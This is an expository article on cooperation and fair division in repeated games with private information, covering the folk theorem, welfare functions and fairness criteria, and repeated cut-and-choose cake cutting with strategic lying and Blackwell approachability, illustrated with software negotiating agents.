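# Cooperation and fair division between AI agents in repeated games with private information

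## Repeated games, private types and measures of a fair share

Game theorists and computer scientists study cooperation and fair division among agents who repeatedly meet over something each of them wants, with no court or manager to enforce a bargain. This work draws on two older literatures. Research on repeated games deals with how the prospect of meeting again changes an agent's best choice now. Research on fair division, which the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus framed in the 1940s as cutting a cake, deals with what counts as a just share and which procedures produce one. Private information causes much of the difficulty in both, because each agent knows things about its own wants and limits that the others have to guess.

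Economists and mathematicians developed most of the theory for players of any kind, including people, firms and states. The players can now also be software. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that each train a system to negotiate for them, without coordinating, so the systems first meet after deployment. Such systems may have to negotiate prices or divide the hours of a shared machine, and there is no guarantee that they will agree on shares both owners would accept as fair, or keep to those shares afterwards.

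### One round, then many

A stage game is a single encounter in which each player picks an action and the combination of actions determines each player's payoff. The best-known one is the prisoner's dilemma, which the textbook chapter *Repeated Games* presents as two construction firms bidding for city contracts. Each firm earns 3 if both bid high and 1 if both bid low. If only one bids low, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. A low bid earns more whatever the rival does (5 rather than 3 if the rival bids high, 1 rather than 0 if the rival bids low), so two firms that meet once both bid low and earn 1 each.

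In a repeated game, the players play the same stage game round after round and can react to what has happened so far. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to this one. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ now, and a payoff of 1 in the round after that is worth δ². δ can also be the probability that another round takes place, in which case the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). Multiplying the discounted total by (1 − δ) gives an average payoff per round, which can be compared with the payoff from a single round.

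Now suppose one firm bids high until its rival undercuts it, and from then on bids low for ever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. A rival that never undercuts averages 3. A rival that always undercuts gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, an average of 5(1 − δ) + 1δ, or 5 − 4δ. Bidding high is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, that is, when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The undercutter averages 4 when δ is 1/4, so cooperation breaks down, but only 2 when δ is 3/4. In other games of this kind, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation is likewise the one-off gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheating payoff and the punishment payoff. A harsher punishment therefore lets less patient players cooperate.

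### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

A player's minimax value is the payoff it can secure however the others act. For each contractor that is 1, because its rival can always bid low and its best response is then to bid low too. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the stage game's outcomes yields them on average. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than its minimax value. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

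*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the basic proof. Everyone follows an agreed plan, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its minimax value from then on. To a patient player, this loss outweighs any momentary gain. The threat is credible only if the others would carry it out. The contractors would, because bidding low is each firm's best reply to low bids, but in other games punishing can hurt the punisher more than the player being punished. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by limiting the punishment's length. Both players use their minimax strategies against each other for a set number of rounds, then return to the plan, and if either stops early, the count restarts. With more players, the group must also be able to reward those who did the punishing, and sometimes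 it can't. In one of the paper's three-player games, everyone always receives the same payoff, so no credible plan keeps the average payoff below 1/4, even though any two players acting together could hold the third to zero.

There must also be no last round that everyone can see coming. If the contractors know that the hundredth contract is the final one, both bid low on it. Nothing then remains to deter a low bid on the ninety-ninth, and the reasoning runs back to the first. (A slight doubt about whether the opponent is playing for its own payoff at all can restore cooperation, which is where reputation comes in.)

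The folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain a fair division, but it gives no reason to expect one, because they can also sustain a very unfair one. If the contractors alternate between rounds in which both bid high and rounds in which only the first firm bids low, and both are very patient, the first firm averages 4 and the second 1.5. The second firm does badly, but better than the 1 it would get in a price war, and by the arithmetic used above a grim trigger sustains this arrangement once δ reaches about 0.84. This takes much more patience than the even arrangement, because the second firm has less to lose. Efficiency doesn't rule out this division, since no other outcome would make one firm better off without making the other worse off. Permanent low bidding, which gives each firm 1, is also an equilibrium at every discount factor.

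### Measures of a fair share

Players who want one particular outcome out of so many stable ones need a further standard, and fair division offers several. Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024), in *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting*, use the customary model, in which a cake stands for any resource whose parts differ, such as land, time or computer memory. Each agent has its own values for the parts, the values add up, and the whole cake is worth exactly 1 to each agent. In these terms:

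- A division among n agents is proportional if each values its own share at 1/n or more.
- It is envy-free if no agent prefers another's share to its own.
- It is equitable if each agent values its own share as highly as the others value theirs.

When two agents split the whole cake, the first two conditions are equivalent: each agent must get at least half by its own valuation. Equitability is a separate condition. Suppose two agents share a server every day. A trading agent puts 0.8 of the value on the day hours and 0.2 on the night hours, while a rendering agent puts 0.5 on each. If the trading agent takes the day and the rendering agent takes the night, neither envies the other, but the division isn't equitable because they value their shares at 0.8 and 0.5. If the trading agent gives up about 23 per cent of the day hours, both value their shares at about 0.615. An equitable division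 can still waste value. Splitting both the day and the night in half would give each agent a share it values at 0.5, but both would prefer the 0.615 division.

Economists more often rank outcomes with a welfare function, which scores the payoffs of the whole group. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs, the egalitarian function takes the lowest one, and the Nash function multiplies the players' gains over what each would get without a deal. Stastny and colleagues show that these functions can favor different outcomes in a game where two players each choose B or S and get nothing unless they match. Matching on B gives the players 4 and 1, and matching on S gives them 2 each. They may also choose between B and S with a coin flip that both can see.

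| Plan | Payoffs | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 and 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 and 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Shared coin | 3 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Each rule picks a different row. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises the formal argument for the product, which is the only solution that is efficient, treats the players symmetrically, ignores options that nobody would choose, and does not depend on the units in which each player measures its payoffs. The last property matters where agents report their own values, because an agent that multiplies all its numbers by ten can change which outcome has the highest sum, but not which has the highest product. Maximising the sum can also leave a player worse off than with no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution is an alternative to the Nash rule that rests on different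 axioms and gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Welfare functions can rule out some efficient equilibria. Stastny and colleagues compare an equilibrium that pays 15 and 10 with one that pays 1 and 11. Both are efficient, but no welfare function that ignores which player is which would rank the second higher. Reasonable parties could defend any of the outcomes that remain, and can disagree in good faith about which to choose.

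### What an agent can hide

All of these measures assume the agents' values are known, but in most real dealings only the agent itself knows its values. Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* gives the standard formulation, in which, before the first round, the state of the world is drawn at random and each player receives its own signal about it. The state then stays fixed throughout play. Renault's examples include firms that do not know their competitors' production costs. An agent's private type is what it alone knows about its own payoffs or goals.

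Acting on private information in a repeated game reveals it to the opponent, which limits its value. Renault illustrates this with two players whose interests are strictly opposed and two equally likely payoff tables, of which only the first player knows the true one. If that player uses its knowledge openly, it can count on an expected payoff of 1/2 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because its first move shows the opponent which table is the true one. If it plays as though it knew nothing, it secures an expected payoff of 1/4 in every round, which is the best it can do in the long run.

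An agent's private information may be a payoff, such as how much it values the day hours or the lowest price it would take. It may instead be the agent's rule of fairness, in which case cooperation can fail even when every payoff is common knowledge. In the matching game above, a player who wants the largest total payoff chooses B, a player who wants to make the smaller payoff as large as possible chooses S, and both get zero until one of them switches. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It can look just like bad faith, so an agent may punish a partner who was trying to be fair.

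Agents can also hide what they do, for instance by running extra jobs on the shared server at night. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, prove that patient players can still sustain the usual range of payoffs when they see only public results that depend partly on chance. Their central condition is that cheating by different players must produce different patterns of results. If the server slows down in the same way whichever agent overuses it, both know that something is wrong but neither can tell whom to punish. If the patterns differ, the agents can identify the culprit after enough rounds.

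Better monitoring does not help against an agent that pretends to be another type. In the server example, the rendering agent values day and night equally, but it could act every day as if it valued them at 0.8 and 0.2, like its partner. One equitable division for two such agents gives it the whole night and 37.5 per cent of the day hours, so that each side appears to hold exactly 0.5. By its true values, the rendering agent gets about 0.69, up from 0.615, while the trading agent drops to 0.5. The trading agent could inspect every log and find no evidence of the pretence, because a partner that truly preferred the day would have made the same choices. Any punishment for this record would also fall on that honest partner.

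The players can settle on a plan under which lying brings no gain. Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, formalizes this as incentive compatibility, which requires that no type of the informed player gains by acting as another type would. The plan must also meet the older requirement that each player's expected payoff never falls below what it could secure alone. Incentive compatibility can rule out divisions that the folk theorem would allow if everyone's values were known.

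### Software agents as players

A textbook player knows the game and plays a best response to the others' strategies. A software agent may fall short of this in several ways, and each changes what a partner can expect of it.

Some agents are learning algorithms with a guaranteed limit on regret, the total an agent loses over all rounds against a stated benchmark. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss shrinks towards zero; a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds is 0.01 per round. The strength of the guarantee depends on the benchmark. *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (2026) measures the player who chooses between two pieces of cake against taking the better piece in every round, and the player who cuts against the Stackelberg value, the most a first mover can get when it knows how the other will respond. A weaker benchmark for the chooser would be whichever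 of "always left" and "always right" was better in hindsight. An agent that meets the stricter benchmark takes its favourite piece nearly every time and so keeps revealing its tastes. Brânzei and colleagues prove that a cutter who knows of such a guarantee can exploit it.

Other agents are trained policies, fixed maps from what the agent has observed to what it does next. A frozen policy carries out its punishments even when doing so no longer benefits it, which makes its threats more believable than a textbook player's. It also cannot adapt to a partner with a different idea of fairness unless its training prepared it for that. A language model that acts on a prompt is even harder to classify. It has instructions in words, but usually no payoff function that anyone can inspect and no guarantee about its regret, so researchers need experiments to find out how it treats a partner over fifty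 rounds.

Software also makes it easier to escape punishment. In *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Berker and Conitzer (2024) consider a game in which each player gets 8 from mutual cooperation, 14 from cheating a cooperator, and 4 from mutual defection. If two players cannot change partners, a grim trigger sustains cooperation when the discount factor is at least (14 − 8)/(14 − 4) = 0.6. In a large anonymous pool it fails at any discount factor, because a player can cheat, leave, and cheat the next partner. Berker and Conitzer note that agents such as trading bots may conceal their identities more easily than people can. Their solution is to start every new partnership with low payoffs. Partners get 4 in the first round, 5 in the second and 8 from then on, and anyone who cheats has to start again with someone else. A player who always cheats in the second round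 gets 4 and then 11, an average of 7.5 per round, which is less than the 8 per round from staying. The drawback is that honest partners must also go through the two low-payoff rounds each time they meet someone new.

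## Repeated cake cutting: how the divider learns the chooser's tastes

In cut-and-choose, one person cuts something in two and the other takes whichever piece they prefer. If they do this only once, the cutter can guarantee herself half by making two pieces she values equally. She can do better if they repeat it every day, because she learns more about the chooser's tastes from each choice. Brânzei and colleagues work out how much she can gain this way and how far the chooser can protect himself by hiding his tastes.

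### The game

In each of T rounds, Alice and Bob divide an identical cake, represented by the interval from 0 to 1. Alice cuts it at one point, Bob sees the cut and takes the left or right piece, and Alice gets the other. (In the version that Aumann and Maschler first studied, both players move at once.) Each player adds up the value it gets over all T rounds, without discounting. Neither knows the other's tastes, which are described by a value density. Where a player's density is 1.5, a short stretch of cake is worth 1.5 times its length to that player. The densities stay between two positive constants, so each player places some value on every part of the cake.

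A player's midpoint is the point where a cut makes two pieces the player values equally. Suppose Alice values the cake evenly, so her midpoint is 1/2, while Bob's density is 0.5 on the left half and 1.5 on the right half. The left half is worth 0.25 to Bob. He needs another sixth of the cake at the higher density to reach 0.5, so his midpoint is 2/3.

If Alice cuts anywhere to the left of 2/3, Bob prefers the right piece and she keeps the left one. Her best cut is therefore at 2/3, or slightly to the left so that Bob isn't indifferent. She then gets 2/3, her Stackelberg value, and he gets 1/2. The cautious cut at her own midpoint gives her only 1/2 and Bob 0.75. The equitable cut lies between the two, at 0.6, where each of them values their share at 0.6. As Alice learns Bob's tastes, she moves the cut to the right, so the split first becomes more equal and then favours her.

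Alice would get the same 2/3 if Bob were the cutter and cautiously cut at his own midpoint, because she would choose the left piece. In a single round between strangers, the chooser gets whatever the two players gain from having different tastes, but a cutter who has learned the chooser's midpoint gets it instead.

If Alice cuts at 1/2 in every round, her regret relative to her Stackelberg value is 1/6 per round, or T/6 over T rounds. Bob's regret compares his choices with taking the better piece of each cut Alice makes. If he always takes the piece he prefers, which Brânzei and colleagues call playing myopically, his regret is zero, and it stays at zero while his share falls from 0.75 to 0.5. His regret doesn't include this loss, even though his own honesty led to the worse cuts.

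### Binary search

Against a myopic Bob, Alice can find his midpoint by repeated halving. Each round, she cuts in the middle of the stretch where his midpoint could still lie. If he takes the right piece, his midpoint is to the right of the cut or exactly on it; if he takes the left piece, it is to the left.

| Round | Cut | Bob takes | Alice gets | Bob gets | Bob's midpoint is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
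| 1 | 1/2 | right | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1/2 and 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | left | 0.250 | 0.625 | 1/2 and 3/4 |
| 3 | 5/8 | right | 0.625 | 0.563 | 5/8 and 3/4 |
| 4 | 11/16 | left | 0.313 | 0.531 | 5/8 and 11/16 |
| 5 | 21/32 | right | 0.656 | 0.516 | 21/32 and 11/16 |

Bob's share falls steadily towards 1/2. Alice's share climbs towards 2/3 in the rounds when Bob takes the right piece, but whenever she cuts too far to the right she is left with much less than half. Over the five rounds she averages 0.469, slightly less than the 0.5 she could have had for certain. If she then stops searching and cuts at 21/32 every day, she makes up the difference in one round.

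How long she should search depends on how many rounds there are. Over 1,000 rounds, stopping after five cuts gives her a total regret of about 11.4, nearly all of it from settling slightly too far to the left. Ten search cuts reduce that to about 2.6, compared with 167 if she had cut at 1/2 throughout. In the general strategy of Brânzei and colleagues, she searches for a number of rounds proportional to log T, which narrows the location of Bob's midpoint to an interval about 1/T wide. She then cuts just outside that interval, on the side nearer her own midpoint. Each later round adds about 1/T to her regret, so together they add only a constant, and her total regret is of order log T.

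People do much worse at this than the theorem allows. In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018) had 131 people divide eight cakes by various procedures, seven rounds per cake, against automated partners that always answered truthfully. In cut-and-choose, the subjects learned something about their partners, but about 80 per cent made moves that were bound to hurt them, such as cutting further to the left after the partner had taken the right piece. In the example above, Alice would make this mistake if she cut at 0.6 after Bob had taken the right side of 5/8. Bob would be certain to take the right piece again, and Alice would get 0.6 instead of 0.625. In the last two rounds, subjects were told their partners' tastes, but some used the knowledge badly, for instance by shifting their cut in the direction that had helped them under an earlier procedure. A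 short program avoids these mistakes, so the theorem is probably a better guide to software agents than to people.

Seeing the cut before he chooses is an advantage for Bob, but it also lets Alice exploit him. If he had to choose without seeing it and predictably picked the right-hand piece, Alice could cut at 1 and leave him with nothing. He would have to choose at random to protect himself, so Alice could no longer count on getting the piece she wanted. Brânzei and colleagues therefore study exploitation only in the version where Bob sees the cut first.

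### What a few lies can do

Bob can resist by sometimes taking the piece he likes less, and a single lie of this kind can defeat the plain binary search. Suppose he takes the left piece when Alice cuts at 5/8, and loses 0.125 in that round. Alice concludes that his midpoint is to the left of 5/8, never cuts to the right of it again, and settles just short of 5/8. Bob now gets about 0.5625 in every later round instead of 0.5, so he makes up the loss in two rounds.

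Bob loses especially little by lying when Alice cuts near his midpoint, because he values the two pieces almost equally there. If she cuts at 21/32 and he takes the piece he likes less, he loses about 0.03. Alice loses about 0.31, ten times as much, because she gets the short right-hand piece instead of the long left-hand one. As the cut approaches 2/3, Bob's loss approaches zero and Alice's approaches a third of the cake.

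Alice needs some limit on how much Bob will lie. Brânzei and colleagues assume that, whatever Alice does, Bob's strategy keeps his total regret over T rounds within order T^α, for some 0 ≤ α < 1. When α is 0, his losses from lying never exceed a fixed amount, however long the game lasts. When α is 1/2, they can grow like √T, to perhaps about 100 over 10,000 rounds.

If Alice knows α, she can repeat each question until lying becomes too expensive:

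1. She divides the stretch that may contain Bob's midpoint into six parts of equal value to her, which gives her five points to cut at.
2. She cuts at each point about T^((α+1)/2) times and records which piece Bob took more often.
3. Reading from left to right, the majority answers switch once from "right" to "left". She keeps the part where the switch occurs together with a neighbour on each side (or the outer three parts, if the switch comes at one end), and starts again on this half-sized stretch.

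In the running example, the first five cuts are at 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. The cut at 2/3 falls exactly on Bob's midpoint, so he loses nothing there whichever piece he takes. But his choice can't mislead Alice, because the stretch she keeps contains 2/3 either way: she keeps 1/2 to 1 if he mostly takes the right piece, and 1/3 to 5/6 if he mostly takes the left. To mislead her, he would have to fake the majority at 1/2 or 5/6, where he loses 0.5 with each lie. In a game of a million rounds with α equal to 0, Alice cuts 1,000 times at each point, so a false majority at either of those points takes at least 500 lies. Bob would lose at least 250, which is more than he can lose if he has a small fixed limit. Brânzei and colleagues prove that in a long enough game at most one of the five majorities can be false, and only at a point next to Bob's midpoint, which is why Alice keeps the neighbouring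 parts.

Halving the stretch now takes 5,000 rounds, compared with one against a myopic Bob. Alice also has to stop the search earlier, because once the stretch is narrow enough, Bob can lie about any cut within it without losing too much. She then settles on the end nearer her own midpoint, where Bob still prefers the other piece strongly enough that he can rarely choose against it without losing too much.

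Her total regret is of order T^((α+1)/2), up to a logarithmic factor. A rough calculation explains the exponent. To locate Bob's midpoint to within ε, she must repeat each cut about T^α/ε times, since he loses about ε with each lie at that distance. She then loses about εT over the rest of the game because of the remaining error of ε. T^α/ε and εT are equal when ε is T^((α−1)/2), and each is then T^((α+1)/2).

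Alice has no strategy that does much better than this. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, α is 0, and Bob acts as though his midpoint were 0.01 to the left of its true position until he has told 100 lies. In the running example he loses at most 0.03 from each lie, or 3 in total. If Alice cuts between the false and true midpoints often enough to expose him, she loses more than 30 from the 100 lies. If she avoids that stretch, she loses at least 0.01 in every round, or at least 100 over the game. Both of her losses grow in proportion to √T.

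Even an allowance for lying that doesn't grow with the length of the game thus raises Alice's regret from order log T to order √T. But for every α below 1, her average loss per round still goes to zero, and in the running example Bob still ends up with about 1/2. To get more than that in the long run, he has to either accept losses from lying that grow in proportion to T or keep Alice uncertain about how much he is willing to lose.

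The result also depends on Bob valuing every part of the cake. Brânzei and colleagues give a counterexample in which his value density falls rapidly towards zero just to the right of his midpoint. He can then pretend his midpoint is well to the right of its true position, because the cake in between is worth almost nothing to him. Alice's regret is then at least of order T/log T, even if she knows α.

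### When Alice doesn't know how much Bob will lie

If Alice doesn't know α, she can run the same majority-vote search but repeat each cut far more often. Eventually, any Bob whose losses grow no faster than T raised to some power below 1 has to answer truthfully most of the time. Her regret is then of order T/log T, so her average loss per round goes to zero, but extremely slowly. To halve it, she has to square the number of rounds, for example from 1,000 to a million.

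She can't improve on this by much, because an honest Bob and a dishonest one can behave identically. Suppose the honest Bob has his midpoint at 2/3, as in the example, and always takes the piece he prefers, while the dishonest Bob has his midpoint at 5/6 and copies the honest Bob's choices. Their preferences differ only for cuts between 2/3 and 5/6. Against the honest Bob, each of those cuts leaves Alice with less than 1/3 instead of 2/3. If her strategy keeps her regret against him within order T^β, for some β below 1, she therefore makes at most on the order of T^β such cuts. The dishonest Bob has to lie only on those cuts, so his own regret stays within the same order. Alice never detects the lie, so she gets at most 2/3 per round when she could have had 5/6, and loses at least T/6 over T rounds.

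A stronger guarantee against honest partners thus leaves her open to cheating by patient liars. She could get the better rate if she knew Bob's learning algorithm and its regret guarantee. A chooser's source code or published specification is therefore valuable to the cutter even if it contains nothing about his tastes.

### More than one cut

So far, Alice has had to offer one piece from the left end of the cake and one from the right end. This doesn't reduce her share in the running example, because the smallest piece that satisfies Bob is a third of the cake from the dense half, and she can separate it with a single cut. With other tastes, the restriction can reduce her share a lot. Suppose Bob's density is 1.5 on the middle half of the cake and 0.5 towards both ends. His midpoint is now 1/2, the same as hers, so she can never get more than 1/2 with one cut. With two cuts, she can offer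 him the middle third, from 1/3 to 2/3, which is worth 0.5 to him, and keep both ends, which are worth 2/3 to her.

In *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, Brânzei and Phillips study the game in which Alice makes k cuts each round and sorts the intervals into two piles for Bob to choose from. Her Stackelberg value never falls as k grows, since she can leave cuts unused, but it becomes harder for her to learn what she needs to know about Bob's tastes.

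With one cut, Alice only has to find a single number, but with two she has to find the best of a whole family of intervals that Bob values at exactly 1/2, one for every possible left end. For the Bob who likes the middle, an interval that starts at 0 ends at 1/2 and leaves her 1/2. One that starts at 1/8 ends at about 0.54 and leaves her about 0.58, and one that starts at 1/4 leaves her the full 2/3. She doesn't know any of this in advance, so she sets up a grid of left ends and runs a separate binary search for each matching right end. A grid with spacing ε takes about 1/ε searches, and its gaps add about εT to her regret afterwards. The best ε is about 1/√T, which makes her regret against a myopic Bob of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

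The order is the same for any fixed number of cuts greater than one. With three or more, Alice can't try out every family of pieces, so she maps Bob's whole density. She finds his midpoint, takes a short interval next to it as a reference, and uses his choices to mark off further intervals that he values about the same. Once these intervals cover the cake, she computes her best partition from the map and shifts it slightly in Bob's favour to make sure he takes the pile she intends for him.

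Brânzei and Phillips prove that √T is also a lower limit by giving Bob's tastes a small variation that Alice has to search for. Over a short stretch of width w, his density is 2 and then 1 instead of a steady 1.5. The stretch's total value to him is unchanged, so Alice learns nothing about the variation unless she cuts inside the stretch. Finding it would raise her Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to w. There are about 1/w places to look, and she loses a fixed amount each time she looks in the wrong one. If she never finds it, she loses about wT over the game. When w is about 1/√T, she loses about √T whether or not she searches.

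If Bob also lies, Alice has to run about 1/ε searches and repeat each cut about T^α/ε times, for a total of about T^α/ε² rounds. The remaining error still adds εT to her regret. If she knows α, this gives a regret of order T^((2+α)/3) for two cuts, again up to a logarithmic factor, and Brânzei and Phillips show that the exponent can't be lowered. For three or more cuts, there is a gap between their upper and lower bounds. The table omits constants and any logarithms that multiply a power of T.

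| Partitions allowed | Bob always takes his favourite | Bob's regret is of order T^α, α known | α unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut | log T | T^((1+α)/2) | T/log T |
| Two cuts | √T | T^((2+α)/3) | T/log T |
| Three or more, fixed number | √T | between T^((2+α)/3) and T^((3+α)/4) | T/log T |
| Any partition | at least T/(log T)² | at least T/(log T)² | at least T/(log T)² |

The impostor argument also works in the game with more cuts, where Brânzei and Phillips have the impostor imitate the Bob of the running example. The impostor's true density is 0.25 on the left half and 1.75 on the right half, so he prefers the right half more strongly than that Bob does. If Alice knew his tastes, she could get 5/7 and leave him 1/2. Because he behaves like the milder Bob, she gets about 2/3, a loss of 1/21 in every round, and he gets about 0.58.

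The last row of the table covers the case where Alice may divide the cake into any two sets, however finely interleaved. This gives her the most to gain, because she can offer Bob just enough of the parts he values most for their size to make up half his total, and keep everything else. But Brânzei and Phillips prove that no deterministic strategy can keep her regret within any power of T below 1, even if Bob never lies. They split the left half of the cake into infinitely many intervals that get narrower towards 0. In each interval, Bob's density is 2 on one side and 2/3 on the other, and Alice must learn separately for each interval which side is denser. His density is 2/3 on the whole right half. The denser sides add up to a quarter of the cake and are worth 1/2 to Bob, so if Alice knew them all, she could keep the remaining 3/4. But she learns at most one bit per round from Bob's choice.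 After T rounds, she may still not know which side is denser in a large share of the first 10T or so intervals, and the intervals shrink so slowly that she keeps losing about 1/(log T)² per round from wrong guesses.

A larger choice of partitions thus increases what Alice can gain from knowing Bob's tastes, but also protects Bob by making those tastes harder to learn. Finer cuts are valuable to Alice only because they follow the details of his tastes, and she has to learn those details from answers that still show only which of two piles he chose. How much protection Bob gets depends on how intricate his tastes are. If they are as simple as in the running example, only one number matters, and Alice can find it with one cut at a time if she guesses that they are this simple. The lower bounds describe the worst case, in which Bob's tastes are arranged to be hard to learn.

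Even if direct questions were allowed, Alice might need many of them to get close to her best division. Brânzei and Phillips also consider a mediator who can ask each player to mark off a piece of a given value or state the value of a marked piece, and who gets true answers. With one cut, two questions are enough to find Alice's best division exactly. With two or more cuts, getting within ε of her Stackelberg value takes a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, so ten times the precision requires about ten times as many questions.

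## Repeated cake cutting: how either player can hold the split at one half

Once Alice has found Bob's midpoint, she gets 2/3 of the cake every day by her own valuation and leaves Bob with 1/2 by his. This continues if Bob always takes his favourite piece. Brânzei and colleagues prove that he can instead hold Alice's long-run average to about one half, while averaging at least about one half himself, whatever she does. Alice can do the same to Bob, and neither needs to know the other's preferences.

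### Steering an average into a target

Alice has the harder task, because she wants to cap Bob's payoff without knowing his tastes. She knows which pieces he has taken, so for any tastes he might have, she can work out what his average payoff would have been so far. She tries to push all of these averages down to 1/2 or below, so that the cap holds whatever his actual tastes are.

David Blackwell studied problems of this form in 1956. In each round, a player receives a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single payoff. She wants the average vector to end up in some target set, whatever her opponent does. If she can guarantee this, the set is called approachable. Blackwell's method uses only the current average. She finds the point of the target set nearest to it, then picks an action whose payoff won't push the average further from the target in that direction, whatever the opponent does.

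Renault gives the formal version. Let C be the target, z any point outside it, and z′ the point of C nearest to z. The player needs an action, possibly a random one, whose expected payoff vector g satisfies

(g − z′) · (z − z′) ≤ 0

against every action of the opponent. Geometrically, g lies on the far side of a flat boundary that passes through z′ at right angles to the line from z. If she always plays such an action when the average is outside C, the expected distance from the average to C after t rounds is at most 2M/√t, where M is the length of the longest payoff vector.

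The proof is short. Let D be the expected squared distance after t rounds and D′ the same quantity one round later. The condition removes the term that could make the errors build on one another, which leaves

(t + 1)²D′ ≤ t²D + 4M².

So t² times the squared distance grows by at most 4M² per round. After t rounds it is at most 4M²t, so the squared distance is at most 4M²/t. When the terms are single numbers instead of vectors and the target is zero, the rule is that the next term must never have the same sign as the current average.

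For example, suppose there are two candidates for Bob. The first is the Bob of the running example, who prefers the right half of the cake. The second is his mirror image, who prefers the left half and has his midpoint at 1/3. Alice first cuts at 1/2, and Bob takes the right piece. That piece is worth 0.75 to the first candidate, which puts him 0.25 above one half. It is worth only 0.25 to the second, who is below one half and needs no correction. Alice therefore cuts next at 2/3, where both pieces are worth exactly 1/2 to the first candidate.

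Suppose Bob now takes the left piece, which is worth 0.833 to the left-lover. Both candidates are ahead in total, the right-lover by 0.25 and the left-lover by 0.083, a ratio of three to one. Alice then cuts at 0.6, which balances their interests in the same ratio. If Bob takes the left piece there, the right-lover gets 0.1 less than one half and the left-lover gets 0.3 more. If he takes the right piece, the right-lover gets 0.1 more and the left-lover gets 0.3 less. With the right-lover's change weighted three times as heavily, the total change is zero either way, so Bob gains nothing from seeing the cut before he chooses.

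Because of this balance, if Alice cuts at 1/2 whenever neither candidate is ahead, the sum of the squares of the two candidates' leads rises by at most 1/8 per round. After t rounds neither lead can exceed √(t/8), so after 1,000 rounds neither candidate can have averaged more than about 0.511.

### A list that covers every possible Bob

Blackwell's construction needs a finite number of candidates, but Bob could have any of uncountably many densities. Brânzei and colleagues replace these densities with a countable list that comes as close as desired to each one. For every whole number n, they divide the cake into n equal slices and list every density that is a whole number on each slice and averages 1 over the cake. Two slices give three densities (2 and 0, 1 and 1, 0 and 2), while ten slices give 92,378. A density of 0.5 is not a whole number, but narrow slices that alternate between 0 and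 1 approximate it well.

The candidates with n slices share a total weight of 1/2ⁿ equally, which keeps the infinite sums finite. In each round, Alice cuts at a point x where

Σ w · e · (V(x) − 1/2) = 0.

The sum runs over all candidates. For each one, w is its weight, e is how far its average so far exceeds 1/2 (or zero if it doesn't), and V(x) is its value for the piece to the left of x. Some x always makes the sum zero. At x = 0 the left piece is worth nothing under any candidate, so the sum is negative or zero, at x = 1 it is positive or zero, and it changes continuously in between. Alice must be able to cut the cake at any point to use this. If Bob takes the right piece, every V(x) − 1/2 changes sign and the sum is still zero, so the same strategy works whether or not he sees the cut first.

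Alice protects her share by adding her own density to the list. A Bob with the same tastes would get 1 minus whatever she gets, so holding this imaginary Bob to at most one half guarantees her at least one half.

Alice does not need to randomise, and the guarantee holds for every possible course of play, not just on average. It is one-sided, because Bob can end up with much less than half if he keeps taking pieces he dislikes, and Alice's strategy does not compensate him.

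### Bob's side: alternating and flipping coins

When Bob has to choose before he sees the cut, he can take the left or right piece on the flip of a fair coin. For either player, with valuation V and any cut a, the expected payoff is

½V([0, a]) + ½V([a, 1]) = ½V([0, 1]) = ½.

Alice cannot change this. The guarantee holds only in expectation, so one of them may be lucky in a particular run, but the luck averages out over many rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the standard deviation of either player's average is at most 0.005.

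When Bob does see the cut, he doesn't need the coin. Simply alternating between left and right would fail, though, because Alice would soon notice. She would cut at 0 on his left days and at 1 on his right days, so he would get an empty piece every time.

Brânzei and colleagues have the chooser alternate between right and left pieces, keeping a separate alternation for each part of the cake. If the game lasts T rounds, he mentally divides the cake into about √T intervals that he values equally. The first time Alice cuts inside an interval, he takes the right piece, the next time she cuts inside that interval, he takes the left, and so on. Two such cuts are close together, so his two pieces nearly add up to a whole cake. Alice can still cut slightly further right when he is due to take the right piece and slightly further left when he is due to take the left, but over the pair she gains no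 more than her value for that interval.

In the running example with 10,000 rounds, Bob uses 100 intervals, each worth 0.01 to him. On the left half of the cake, which he values less, an interval is 0.02 wide, so it is worth 0.02 to Alice. She gets at most 1.02 from any pair of rounds, and Bob gets at least 0.99. Each interval may also have one last unpaired cut, which accounts for at most 100 of the 10,000 rounds. By the same arithmetic, Alice gets at least 0.98 from each pair and Bob at most 1.01, so this strategy keeps both averages near one half even if Alice plays badly.

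### How long the guarantees take

The formulas depend on the highest density Δ and the lowest density δ that either player can have, which are 1.5 and 0.5 in the running example. (This δ is not the discount factor.)

| Guarantee | Bound on the average | Within 0.1 of one half after |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's cap on Bob | 1/2 + (5Δ + 11)/ln(2t/5) | about 5.5 × 10⁸⁰ rounds |
| Alice's own minimum | 1/2 − 4/√(t − 1) | 1,601 rounds |
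| Bob's cap on Alice | 1/2 + (Δ/(2δ) + 2)/√T | 1,225 rounds |
| Bob's own minimum | 1/2 − 1/√T | 100 rounds |

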